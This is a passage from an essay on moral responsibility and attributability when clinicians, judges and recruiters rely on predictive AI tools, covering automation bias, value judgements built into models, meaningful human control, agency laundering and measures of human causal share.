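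They think that being a wrongdoer is bad for a person even without such consequences. Suppose your daughter Anna and another girl have injured each other in a fight. One attacked and the other defended herself, but neither remembers which, and nobody will ever find out. You would still hope, for Anna's sake, that she was not the attacker. If being a wrongdoer is bad for a person in this way, the government has some reason to prefer the AI system, because there would be fewer wrongdoers.

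Munch and colleagues assume that responsibility gaps exist and that the system decides alone. A clinician who receives predictions still makes the decision, so she can still do wrong. But if she relies reasonably on a good model, some errors that would have been her fault without it are no longer her fault, which on Munch and colleagues' view is good for her. The patient benefits only if there are also fewer errors. A hospital could also protect its staff from blame so well that nobody had a motive to check the scores, as Baum and colleagues fear. Munch and colleagues accept that their reason for welcoming gaps may be outweighed in most real cases.

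### Automation bias as an excuse

Now suppose the clinician never opened the man's drug chart, because a score of 0.04 made her feel there was no need. The experiments on automation bias suggest that many clinicians would have done the same. This makes her mistake easier to understand, but a common failing can still be blameworthy, as using a phone while driving is. She has an excuse only if nobody could reasonably have expected her to do better, which depends on what she knew and how much time she had.

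In one version of the case, the hospital had trained her well. She knew that the model left out regular medicines and that people tend to stop looking after a low score. She had eight patients that morning, and the chart was at the end of the bed. Automation bias may explain why she didn't read it, but it doesn't excuse her, because she knew about the danger and could have guarded against it in a minute by reading the chart. People also seem able to resist the bias somewhat, since participants in the flight experiments made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their decisions.

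In another version, she had forty patients to review before noon and a manager who counted late discharges. The list of medicines was in a pharmacy system she could not open. Nobody had told her what the model left out, and the hospital had assured staff that the model was more accurate than they were. She spent three minutes with the man and relied on the score. Babushkina thinks that people who use AI may be to blame for their ignorance unless someone deceived or forced them, because they remain free and can obtain the relevant information. This clinician could not obtain it, and she could not have kept every patient with a low score in hospital just in case. It would be unfair to blame her for the death, though she might deserve some blame if she had worked like this for months without telling anyone it was unsafe.

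Her signature is on the form, which makes her the easiest person to blame. Smith and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs blame that belongs partly to others. In this version, the blame belongs mainly to the managers who made checking impossible, if they knew or should have known what would happen. Baum and colleagues doubt that people so far from a decision can foresee a particular harmful output, but the managers did not need to foresee this man's death to be at fault. Suppose the model seriously underestimates the risk for 1 in 200 patients, and clinicians with enough time catch half of these errors. If a hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year, 25 go home with an unnoticed error when clinicians have time to check, and 50 when they don't. The managers can foresee that removing this time will send more patients home with errors, even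 though they cannot know which patients.

Baum and colleagues similarly suggest that if Herbert doesn't know enough about biased software to become suspicious, someone else may be indirectly responsible for not preparing him for his job. The managers may also have an excuse, for example if they had asked for more staff and the health authority had refused to pay. The heavy caseload does not excuse the company if it knew that missing medicines made the scores unreliable and did not tell the hospital.

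## Whose value judgements does the decision express?

If the model gives a patient a risk of 0.02 and he goes home and recovers, nobody looks for someone to blame, but it still makes sense to ask whose decision it was. When we call a judge lenient or a doctor cautious, we assume that their decisions express their values. Zeiser argues that decision-support software can undermine this assumption even when all its outputs are correct.

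### The attributability gap

Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter with one job to offer and many applicants. If she read every application herself, she would apply her own standards. She wants a diverse workforce with a balance of men and women, but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She values a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. The choice would be hers because it would reflect these judgements and how she trades them off.

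Susan doesn't have time for this, so she uses software that ranks the applicants and recommends a few. She understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or takes account of diversity, and she can't easily change either. Suppose it gives a man a high score because he worked every weekend in his last job, and Susan hires him. She made the decision, but it rests on a view of overwork that she rejects.

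Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It occurs when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome and that its user has not endorsed. The gap can exist even if the new employee is excellent and the software had every fact about him right. Checking the software for mistakes would therefore not reveal that Susan's decision expressed somebody else's idea of a good candidate.

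### Values behind a bare prediction

A recommendation must rest on some view of what is worth having, so Susan's software involves values. Zeiser extends the argument to descriptive systems, pointing out that how people establish facts also shows what they are like. They differ in how sure they want to be before acting, how thoroughly they gather evidence and how careful they are not to disadvantage marginalised groups. A doctor who orders one more test before reassuring a patient shows caution before any question of treatment arises. If she relies on a model instead, its developers have already made some of these choices for her.

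Zeiser cites a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that classifies faces by gender. The software made the most errors on women with darker skin, largely because of the images its developers had trained it on. He attributes this to carelessness, not to a deliberate choice. But choosing better images would also have required value judgements, for example about which kinds of diversity matter. Someone who uses the software may care much more about such errors than its developers did.

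The clinician in the discharge example cares most about preventable deaths, so she considers a missed deterioration nine times as bad as a needless stay. The software company had two models, A and B, and sold B to the hospital because its squared error was lower. Among the 100 test patients, she would send home 4 who later deteriorated if she used B, but only 1 if she used A. She applies the same threshold of 0.10 with both models, but with B her decisions look like those of someone much less worried about deaths.

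B produces only two scores, 0.75 and about 0.04, so everyone with a threshold between them makes the same decisions. A clinician who thinks a missed deterioration is 20 times as bad as a needless stay would discharge the same patients as one who thinks it is only half as bad, and nobody could infer from the discharges which view the clinician held. Most real models produce many more scores, so such differences are more likely to affect decisions.

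The clinician using B may be doing what is right by her own standards with the information she has, but she doesn't know that the company rejected a model better suited to her priorities. She therefore has no reason to look more closely at patients with low scores. A doctor in a hospital without a scanner also has limited information, perhaps because the managers valued other things more, and her decisions are still her own. But she knows that she has no scanner and can allow for it, for example by keeping doubtful cases in for longer.

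### Laboratory tests, testimony and published studies

Doctors constantly rely on facts that other people established, and those people also made value judgements. Many laboratories mark a result as abnormal if it falls outside the range that covers the middle 95 per cent of healthy people. About 1 healthy person in 20 therefore gets an abnormal result, and somebody must have judged that number of false alarms acceptable. Few doctors have asked whether they agree, but nobody concludes that the prescriptions these doctors write are not their own. Zeiser accepts that people can hardly avoid depending on testimony and scientific studies in this way.

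He replies that machine learning may be different because developers make value judgements at many stages, often by intuition rather than a formal method. He cites the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who compared choosing a model's inputs to a "dark art" that textbooks rarely cover. A clinical trial usually has a written protocol stating what the researchers measured, whereas only one engineer may remember why the company left out patients' regular medicines.

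This reply describes poor practice, which the company could correct by recording and publishing its choices. Human experts also make judgements they can't fully explain. Philosophers of science have similarly disputed whether to trust researchers who use opaque AI. Koskinen holds that such trust is rational only if someone can explain, on request, how the system classifies cases and why it classified a particular one as it did. Otherwise, she argues, nobody can vouch for the value judgements involved. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, objects that she overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are. A nurse who says that a patient "looks wrong" may be unable to state her criteria, but a doctor who acts on the warning still makes his own decision.

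Two other differences seem more important than documentation. First, doctors learn about reference ranges during their training, and their professions can debate and revise them, so a doctor who uses them has at least had a chance to object. No such debate preceded the company's choice of squared error. Second, a laboratory result is only one of many facts the doctor has to weigh, whereas the discharge score already combines dozens, so someone else has done more of the weighing.

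Both differences are matters of degree. A new blood test from a single manufacturer may have received as little discussion as the model. Zeiser concedes that attributability may come in degrees, depending on how well users understand a tool and how closely their values match those built into it. This answers the objection, but it also means a doctor who relies on a laboratory test loses a little authorship. He adds that whether a gap is a problem depends on how much individual agency matters for the task. Agency matters little when a doctor reads a blood count, and far more when she decides whether a dying man can go home.

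### Values that make no difference

Sometimes the values built into a tool don't affect the decision. Suppose the 8 patients with high scores from B are all among the 30 with high scores from A. The clinician would then treat 78 of the 100 patients the same way whichever model she used. By Zeiser's definition, the company's choice of model creates no gap for these patients, because it had no influence on the outcome. She sends the other 22 home, although she would have kept them in if she had used A, and 3 of them deteriorate. Since her screen shows only B's scores, she can't tell which patients are among the 22.

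A harder case is one where the built-in values affect the decision but match the user's. Suppose Susan's software marks down workaholics exactly as she would. Zeiser thinks that even then, the decision expresses Susan's agency only if she knows which values are built into the ranking. If she didn't know and later changed her mind about workaholics, she might keep hiring by a standard she had given up, because the ranking would stay the same.

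But this requirement is stricter than the idea he builds on, from Robin Zheng's work on implicit bias. For Zheng, biased behaviour is clearly attributable only to people who would endorse the influence of their bias if they were aware of it. Susan would endorse the software's standard if someone showed it to her, so by Zheng's test the decision already seems to be hers.

The difference between the two tests matters little to the applicants, who get the same result either way, but it matters more to Susan. Without knowing the standard, she can neither be sure she agrees with it nor defend it to someone she rejected. This is partly why Zeiser wants decision-makers to be answerable as well. If Susan can give the reasons for a decision, she also has good evidence that it reflects her own values.

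### Disclosing, adjusting or leaving out values

Zeiser considers three ways to prevent attributability gaps. The company could disclose the values behind a system so that users can decide whether to endorse them. It could let users adjust those values, or it could try to leave them out by supplying only descriptive information.

Disclosure works if the user agrees with the company's choice of model. The company might tell the clinician that it chose B for its lower squared error and that A would have missed fewer deteriorations. If she thinks the extra needless stays under A would not have been worth it, she can endorse the choice, and the decisions she makes with B become more fully hers. If she disagrees, she has learned that her decisions don't reflect her priorities, but she still has only B, which she can stop using or try to correct by guesswork.

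She may also need to know which values affected a particular patient's score, which heatmaps and similar explanations don't show very well. Zeiser therefore suggests using models that people can understand from the start, where possible. The Public Safety Assessment's points system comes close to this. A judge can see that a defendant got 2 points for being 21 and object that this is too many.

Adjustable systems can accommodate disagreement. The hospital could install both models and ask each clinician for her ratio of *m* to *h*, so that the 9:1 clinician saw A's scores and her 4:1 colleague saw B's. Zeiser discusses Michal Gal's distinction between digital assistants that carry out preferences users state, those that offer a menu, and those that predict preferences from data about the user. Zeiser prefers the first two kinds because users then know which values they are applying. If the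 software instead inferred the clinician's ratio from her past discharges, it might treat the effects of tiredness and full wards as her considered values.

The clinician can adjust only what the company has made adjustable. Changing her ratio won't make a forecast of readmission and death include pain, or add the missing medicines to the inputs. If clinicians use their own ratios, two similar patients may also receive different care because different clinicians were on duty, which many hospitals would rather prevent. One solution is to use the patient's ratio instead. Rosalind McDougall has argued for medical AI with flexible values mainly so that treatment can follow what patients want. A discharge decided this way would express the patient's values more than the clinician's, and most people would probably consider that an improvement.

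When a model supplies only a probability, the clinician does the final weighing, but the company still chooses the target, data and model. She may also be free to choose a ratio that makes no difference to what she does, as with the two scores from B. The hospital could give her more influence by consulting its clinicians before buying a model.

### Meaningful human control

Many discussions of responsibility for AI use a broader standard called meaningful human control, which became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. It holds that humans, not computers, should remain in control of important decisions and so be morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a philosophical account of this standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study based on interviews with physicians, explains the account's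 two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral understanding of what it does.

In this account, a "system" includes people and institutions as well as software. The discharge model has no information about who lives alone, but the ward as a whole could still meet the tracking condition if clinicians asked patients about their homes and acted on the answers. The tracing condition would require someone at the hospital or the company to understand what the model can do and accept responsibility for its use.

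Zeiser thinks these conditions only partly protect attributability. He cites Herman Veluwenkamp's point that the "reasons" in the tracking condition could be either good reasons or the reasons that motivate a particular person. Suppose the medical director understands the model thoroughly, has good reasons for setting the ratio at 9:1 and tells everyone to use it. The director meets the tracing condition, and the ward responds to good reasons. Humans therefore control the discharges, but a clinician who would have chosen 4:1 now makes decisions that mostly express the director's values.

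### Choices that reasons do not settle

The tracking condition also seems to assume that relevant reasons, once someone has weighed them, favour a particular action. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that they often don't. He uses Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better than the other, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, and it usually wouldn't.

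Philosophers disagree about how to choose in such cases. Some think the difficulty comes from vague standards and recommend picking a more precise version of the standard, even if the pick is arbitrary. Ruth Chang argues that a person can create a new reason to choose an option by committing to it. On her view, people shape who they are through such commitments. If she is right, a system that makes these choices for people deprives them of some of their best opportunities to express their values.

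Kozlovski applies this to a system that recommends giving an organ to one patient and not another. Suppose the system's explanation includes the first patient's age, but other facts favour the second patient and the reasons on each side don't settle the choice. The doctor could show that the recommendation was reasonable, but she couldn't explain why the system recommended the first patient without knowing what trade-offs its designers had built in. Kozlovski also worries that people perplexed by such a choice may be reluctant to contest the recommendation, and so lose ownership of the decision.

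One proposal is that systems should make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle the choice. Kozlovski replies that this could make the systems much less useful if such cases are common. A predictive system avoids much of this problem because a predicted risk of 12 per cent is useful whether or not the reasons favour sending the patient home. The full title of *Many roads lead to Rome* includes the complaint that AI "only shows me one road". A probability doesn't recommend any option, so it is less likely to hide the alternatives from the doctor.

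Kozlovski doubts that designers can give every reason a precise weight, because this may require a unit of measurement that doesn't exist. The clinician's ratio, which sets the decision threshold, has the same problem, since there may be no fact that makes 9:1 correct and 6:1 mistaken. If Chang is right, though, the clinician can still commit to 9:1. The hospital would then have a reason to let her choose the ratio instead of asking an expert for the correct one.

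### Contesting a prediction

People who can't inspect or change the values behind a system may still be able to challenge its outputs. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) quotes a description of contestability as "humans challenging machine predictions". It lists features that make this easier, including explanations, requests for human review and tools that let outsiders examine the system. Walmsley argues in *AI and the Value of Transparency* that contestability can be an acceptable alternative when nobody can understand how a system reached its output.

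However, people need grounds to contest a decision, and *Let Me Take Over* points out that an explanation may not be enough. They may also need to examine the decision's fairness and the wider circumstances in which it was made. The clinician can contest a score of 0.04 by pointing out that the patient takes beta blockers. She would find it much harder to contest the company's choice of B, because B is calibrated and each of its scores may look right. Contestability is therefore more useful for correcting facts than for discovering that a model reflects someone else's priorities.

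*Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* argues that contestability is only the first step, and that someone with the authority to change the system must also review the evidence, give reasons and record the outcome, even if the outcome is a refusal. One of its examples is TREWS, a sepsis warning system. Hospitals could record each alert that clinicians dismissed, but the dismissals had institutional consequences only where someone measured and reviewed the patterns. If forty clinicians each override a low score for a patient on beta blockers and nobody compares the cases, the next clinician to see such a patient may trust the score.

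### What the patient is owed

The patient also has an interest in who makes the decision. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She draws on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. When a judge sentences someone to life in prison, or an official refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves a human who "bears the moral weight" by taking responsibility for applying the judgement to them, knowing what it will do to their life. In her view, someone who merely passes on a system's output has not borne that weight.

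Susienka thinks decision-makers lose something as well. A judge who has to sentence the person in front of her has a reason to keep asking whether the law is just. If she only reports results, she may stop asking, and her capacity for moral judgement may weaken.

Susienka also objects to statistical judgements as such. She says she deserves a judgement about her own case, "not a report about people like me in certain limited respects". As an objection to any use of statistics, this goes too far, because a doctor's experience also comes from other patients and ignoring it would be bad medicine. It is more convincing as a demand that someone do more than report the statistic. The woman with pneumonia may accept that the 12 per cent figure describes patients like her, as long as the clinician then considers her four flights of stairs, her daughter and how much she wants to go home.

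A predictive system leaves room for this, since someone still has to decide what to do about a prediction of 12 per cent. But Susienka doubts that human approval is enough, because people under pressure rarely override a system and may feel less responsible for what it produces. A clinician who receives only predictions can still give her patients very little recognition, for example if she signs forty forms before noon and discharges everyone who scores below 0.10 without speaking to them.

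A decision can express a clinician's values without her feeling the burden of making it. Suppose she thinks for months about how bad a missed deterioration is, settles on a ratio of 9:1 and lets the software send out the discharge letters. Her values determine who goes home, but nobody has considered any patient individually. Another clinician relies on a model whose built-in priorities she would reject, but she sits with a frightened man for half an hour, explains why she thinks he can leave and worries about him that evening. Zeiser's account favours the first clinician, and Susienka's favours the second.

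Susienka argues for a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and thinks the public should debate which ones. She accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI, and that using one may sometimes be better than a long delay. Time is also limited on a ward, where spending half an hour with each of forty patients would take twenty hours. A clinician who wants to treat the woman with pneumonia properly may therefore have to spend much less time with the healthy 30-year-old whose risk is 0.01.

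## Dividing responsibility among developer, organisation and decision-maker

The clinician's managers and the software company, rather than the clinician, chose her caseload of forty patients and the discharge model, so they may share responsibility for what happens to her patients.

### What a developer owes

Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that making a factual claim is an action like any other. Everyone has a general duty to consider the foreseeable harm their actions might do, and the job of finding things out doesn't exempt scientists from it. They are reckless if they knowingly take an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they overlook one that a reasonable colleague would have noticed. Douglas allows that scientists could hand this duty to someone else, but that person would have to supervise their choices of method while they worked, and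 the scientists would lose much of their independence.

On this view, the software company makes a claim about a patient whenever its model displays "12%". The company is reckless if it knows that the scores are far too low for patients on dialysis and sells the model without a warning. It is negligent if it never checked the scores for these patients and competent developers do check. If the error comes from something no competent developer would have thought of, Douglas's argument gives no reason to blame the company.

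Kirsten Martin argues in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2019) that a company that designs an algorithm also decides how large a part its users can play in the decision. If the design prevents users from taking responsibility for a choice, Martin holds the company accountable for it. The discharge screen leaves the clinician to weigh a missed deterioration against a needless stay, so the company is not accountable for how she weighs them. It is accountable for the seven-day window and the missing medicines, because she cannot change them. If the company replaced the probability with a red flag at 0.15, it would also be accountable for part of the weighing.

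By Martin's argument, developers therefore have a moral reason to supply predictions instead of recommendations, but they avoid responsibility only for the choices they leave open. If the hospital asked for a simpler screen, it took the choice away from its clinicians with the company's help.

Smith and colleagues argue that companies owe patients a duty of care much like a clinician's, because they enter the clinic intending to influence treatment. The companies tend to describe their role more modestly. An IBM consultant said of Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments, that it "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". Smith and colleagues also point out that developers have no equivalent of the regulator that can strike a careless doctor off the register. If doctors take all the blame for errors, a company has little reason to make its product any safer than it must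 be to sell.

### "We only supplied information"

A trial in Italy tested a similar defence for human forecasters. After months of small tremors in L'Aquila, six scientists and a civil protection official met there on 31 March 2009 to assess the danger. The official told a television interviewer that the scientific community saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people.

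Prosecutors accused the seven men of careless reassurance, which they argued had persuaded some residents to stay indoors on the night of the earthquake instead of going outside, as local people traditionally did after a strong tremor. They did not accuse the men of failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody could have done. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years.

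The different outcomes make moral sense if assessing a danger and reassuring people about it are separate acts. The official knew that frightened residents were deciding where to sleep. He could foresee what they would do if he told them they were safe, and he could have chosen other words. The scientists had less control over what residents heard, although one can still ask whether they should have corrected him. The official could be blamed even though he had recommended nothing.

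A developer's defence also depends on what it could foresee, what it knew about how its forecasts were used, and what it could have changed. Like the managers who set a heavy caseload, a developer can foresee harm without knowing whom it will affect. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) gives the example of software that plans delivery routes. Someone who plans a route by hand rarely finds the shortest one, and the slack lets drivers adapt their day. Software that minimises distance can remove that slack and leave drivers exhausted. The designer cannot know where each driver likes to stop for lunch, but can foresee that a program with one goal will pursue it at the expense of whatever it does not measure.

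A statistician who publishes average readmission rates may have no idea who will read them, whereas the discharge company knows how its predictions will be used, because it sold its model for the morning ward round. A developer may also disclaim a particular use. Rubel, Castro and Pham report in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that the developer of COMPAS made clear that the tool was not designed for sentencing, but a Wisconsin judge still referred to its scores when sentencing Eric Loomis. Such a disclaimer is a good defence against a use the developer had no reason to expect. It becomes a weaker one each time the developer sells the tool to a court that it knows will ignore the warning.

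The company usually has the power to change the design, because only its engineers can retrain the model. If the hospital sets the cut-off for a flag, it has that power instead. A company that can no longer alter an installed model can still write to its customers about a fault. Bellenguez and colleagues conclude that some responsibility moves from the decision-maker to the designer, but they warn that dividing it creates a new danger, because each party may believe that a problem is the other's responsibility. For example, the company may expect clinicians to notice unusual patients, while clinicians assume that the company has tested for them.

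### The organisation's part

The hospital is best placed to close such gaps because it picks the tool, sets the caseload and writes the rules for overriding a score. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) says that to oversee a system properly, people must know how it works, be able to consider what is morally and legally relevant in each case, and be free enough from time pressure to review it critically. A clinician can provide few of these conditions for herself. Buddeberg adds that if nobody understands how the system reached a result, the overseer can at best explain why people use the system, which does not justify the result.

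Override rules can undermine oversight even when every clinician has a formal right to disagree. Suppose it takes two minutes to accept a score and fifteen to record a reason for overriding it. A clinician who overrides ten scores in a morning spends 130 minutes more on paperwork than one who overrides none. Written reasons let others examine the decision later, but the managers who wrote the rule can foresee that tired clinicians will disagree less often. They share responsibility if a clinician accepts a doubtful score to avoid the paperwork.

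Buddeberg draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who observed that people can escape individual blame by pleading ignorance, pointing to their employer or saying that they were powerless. Hospital staff can make all three excuses, and each may be true. Buddeberg replies, following Karl-Otto Apel, that people also share a responsibility to discover problems together and make sure that someone takes on each task. This responsibility is too broad to determine who is to blame for one death, but it explains why managers can be at fault for leaving a task unassigned even if no one has yet been harmed.

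Clinicians in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* worried about being sued for not acting on a risk score, or for not acting fast enough. One imagined being off sick for a few days while the model marked a patient as at risk, and the patient then dying by suicide. Another thought the burden would be lighter if a whole care team saw the score. The score came with no recommended action, but whoever received it might later have to explain why they had not used it. A hospital can reduce this burden by deciding who reads the scores, how soon they must respond and who takes over when they are away.

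### Agency laundering

An organisation can also use software to avoid explaining itself. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by comparison with criminals who hide the source of money by mixing it with honest income. On their definition, someone launders their agency when all of the following are true:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. They give a process, person or other entity a causal role in it.
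3. They present that process or person as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far they themselves caused the results.
5. As a result, they fail to give an adequate account of events for which they are responsible.

Rubel and colleagues imagine a university department head who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but she appoints a committee that she knows will vote for abolition, and tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. If she had appointed the same committee because she believed in democratic government of the department, she would not have laundered her agency. Her colleagues could then have got a full account of her part by asking why she set up the committee.

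The school district in Houston, Texas, used a company's scores, based on pupils' annual test results, to identify ineffective teachers. In the first three years, it removed between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers could not check the calculation, and the district said that correcting one score would mean paying to run the analysis again for everybody. The district defended the scores as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but it used them to judge and dismiss teachers. The American Statistical Association had warned that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on such results.

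The judge in the Loomis case also used a score, but Rubel and colleagues think he did not launder his agency, because he gave his own reasons for the sentence. They admit that he may have found those reasons after seeing the score. If he had deliberated carefully but written only that he agreed with the COMPAS report, he would have laundered his agency despite doing the rest of his job properly. Laundering is thus a failure of answerability, and it can occur even when the decision is not wrong.

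Laundering can also occur without a recommendation, since the Houston scores did not name anyone for dismissal. A descriptive system makes laundering somewhat harder, because somebody has to decide how to act on a score and outsiders can ask who did. But an organisation that treats this decision as obvious can discourage the question. Rubel and colleagues add that claiming nobody is responsible can itself be a form of laundering. Their example is a manufacturer that sells a learning robot without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler, and then blames the unpredictability of machine learning.

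### Blame at the front line

Organisations can avoid blame by pointing to their software, but the people who use it often cannot. Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, and so protect the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects its passengers. Smith and colleagues apply the term to clinicians. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both concentrated on operators' mistakes, although the design of the controls had contributed to those mistakes.

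*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) similarly compares clinicians to the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip. Lawton, who leads work on clinical AI at a Bradford hospital trust, declared his interest as "a potential liability sink". The paper gives two reasons why the problem may persist. A doctor is usually easier to sue than a software company, and a company can get a product to market faster and more cheaply by presenting it as support for a clinician. The company therefore profits from keeping a human in charge, whether or not that person can do much.

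Doctors seem to expect to be held responsible. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a doctor trusted a machine and the patient died, it would still be the doctor's fault, since "the doctor is still supposed to be overseeing it". Lawton and colleagues worry about how a harmful error affects doctors. Learning from mistakes helps many of them cope, but it is hard to learn from an error that nobody can explain, and the only lesson may be to switch the system off.

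Lawton and colleagues suggest replacing recommendations with predictions. A system for diabetes, for example, could forecast blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and the doctor and patient could then discuss which to choose. Doctors already combine information from many colleagues, so Lawton and colleagues think doctors should be more comfortable accepting liability for the result. This is one of the more practical arguments for predictive systems because it considers what the doctor can do as well as who takes responsibility for the decision.

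This division of responsibility, however, depends on the forecasts being sound. A doctor can discuss two predicted risks carefully and still choose the wrong treatment because one figure was wrong. Lawton and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open who is liable for defective information, and they propose that the law on defective products should deal with it. Clinicians' worries about suicide-risk scores also show that people can feel exposed even when a system only predicts.

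### Measuring the human's causal share

Engineers have tried to measure how much a human contributes to a decision made with a machine. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. The entropy *H* of an outcome is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over its possible values, where *p* is the probability of each value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

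Let *Y* be the system's output and *X* the human's action. Where the human has the final say, the human's share of causal responsibility is

Resp = *H*(*X*/*Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*/*Y*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the output is known, and *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the joint entropy of the action and the output. The share is 0 if the output completely determines the action and 1 if the action is unrelated to the output.

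Suppose the discharge screen flags 20 of every 100 patients. The clinician keeps 15 of these in hospital, along with 5 of the other 80. She therefore also keeps in 20 per cent of patients, so *H*(*X*) and *H*(*Y*) are both about 0.72. The four combinations of flag and action have probabilities of 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.75, which gives a joint entropy of about 1.15. Her share is (1.15 − 0.72)/0.72, or about 60 per cent, although she departed from the flag for only 10 of the 100 patients.

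In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the human's share of responsibility depends heavily on whether the human or the system is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. They measure this ability, or sensitivity, as the distance between the average readings for each kind, in standard deviations. When the system is more than twice as sensitive as the human, a rational human's share falls below 20 per cent, because the human does best by mostly following the system. The share rises if the human weighs errors very differently from the system's designers. With a system three times as sensitive as the human, this difference can raise it from less than 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

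Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on 60 students who sorted rectangles by length into "intact" and "defective". A red or green light showed a system's classification. They made the task easy for some students and hard for others, and each student worked with both an accurate and a less accurate system.

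| Student's own ability | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The difference was largest among students who found the task hard but had an accurate system. They contributed almost four times as much as they should have, and would have done better by obeying the light. A larger human share is therefore not always an improvement. A hospital that urged its clinicians to contribute more to each decision might raise their causal share but harm patients.

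Causal share is also a poor guide to moral responsibility. If the 9:1 clinician keeps in every patient with a risk above 0.10 and sends the rest home, the score determines every action and her causal share is 0, even though her values set the threshold. A colleague who ignores the score and tosses a coin has a causal share of 1, although he contributes nothing useful and patients would be right to blame him. The measure compares human variation with the system's output and omits duties, reasons and what either clinician should have known.

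If a clinician's causal share is 12 per cent, the other 88 per cent belongs to the whole automated part of the process. That part depends on what the hospital bought and how it set it up, as well as on the developer, so the figure does not mean that the developer deserves 88 per cent of the blame. Douer and Meyer separate causal responsibility from the duties that come with a role. They worry that organisations give people duties they have little power to fulfil, and that these people will then face unfair legal liability and blame themselves. The measure is more useful for detecting this mismatch between duties and power than for dividing blame.

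The formula describes an average over many cases, so it cannot be applied to one death. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single events. The first compares three estimates of the risk, based on the human's information, the system's information and both together. The human's share of responsibility grows as the combined estimate gets closer to the one based on the human's information alone. The second measures how reasonable the action was. It subtracts the expected utility of the best available action from that of the action taken and raises *e* to the power of the result, so the best action always scores 1.

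For the 9:1 clinician, sending home a patient with a risk of 0.12 has an expected harm of 1.08, compared with 0.88 for keeping the patient in. The difference is 0.20, so the discharge scores about 0.82. If the risk is 0.35, the expected harms are 3.15 and 0.65, and the score falls to about 0.08. This matches the intuition that the second discharge is much harder to defend. But if she kept the 9:1 ratio and counted a needless stay as 10 units of harm instead of 1, the first score would fall from 0.82 to about 0.14. Unlike her decision threshold, the score depends on the unit, so a court or hospital that used it would first have to agree on a scale.

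### How observers assign blame

The public may blame different parties from those who deserve it. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked roughly 200 Americans to consider real defendants from the COMPAS data. In each case, a judge followed advice to grant or deny bail, either from an AI program or from another judge. Participants rated AI and human advisers similarly on blame, liability and causing the outcome. They were more willing to say that a human adviser had the task of protecting the defendant's rights or preventing crime, and the authority and skill to do so. Their strongest demand of both kinds of adviser was that they justify their advice.

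Participants blamed a program almost as much as a person, even though they considered it less fit for the job. But both blame ratings were low, and nobody rated the judge who made the decision, so the study cannot show whether AI advice reduces the blame placed on a judge. The researchers also converted the scores into advice, labelling those from 1 to 5 "grant bail" and the rest "deny bail".

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy studied car warning systems, which are closer to the case of a bare prediction. They found that participants assigned some of the responsibility to a warning system if AI powered it, but not if it was an ordinary instrument, even though participants regarded both as mere tools. The AI also received more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed. If people react similarly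 to hospital software, a developer's reputation may gain more when patients are saved than it loses when patients die.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) comes closest to dividing blame among the parties in a hospital. In two experiments, 780 participants considered a case in which an AI system wrongly classed a patient as low priority and the patient died. They rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. The ratings were similar whether the nurse had to approve each classification or only intervene when necessary. Removing the nurse from the process changed the ratings of all three human parties, and the nurse's rating changed most.

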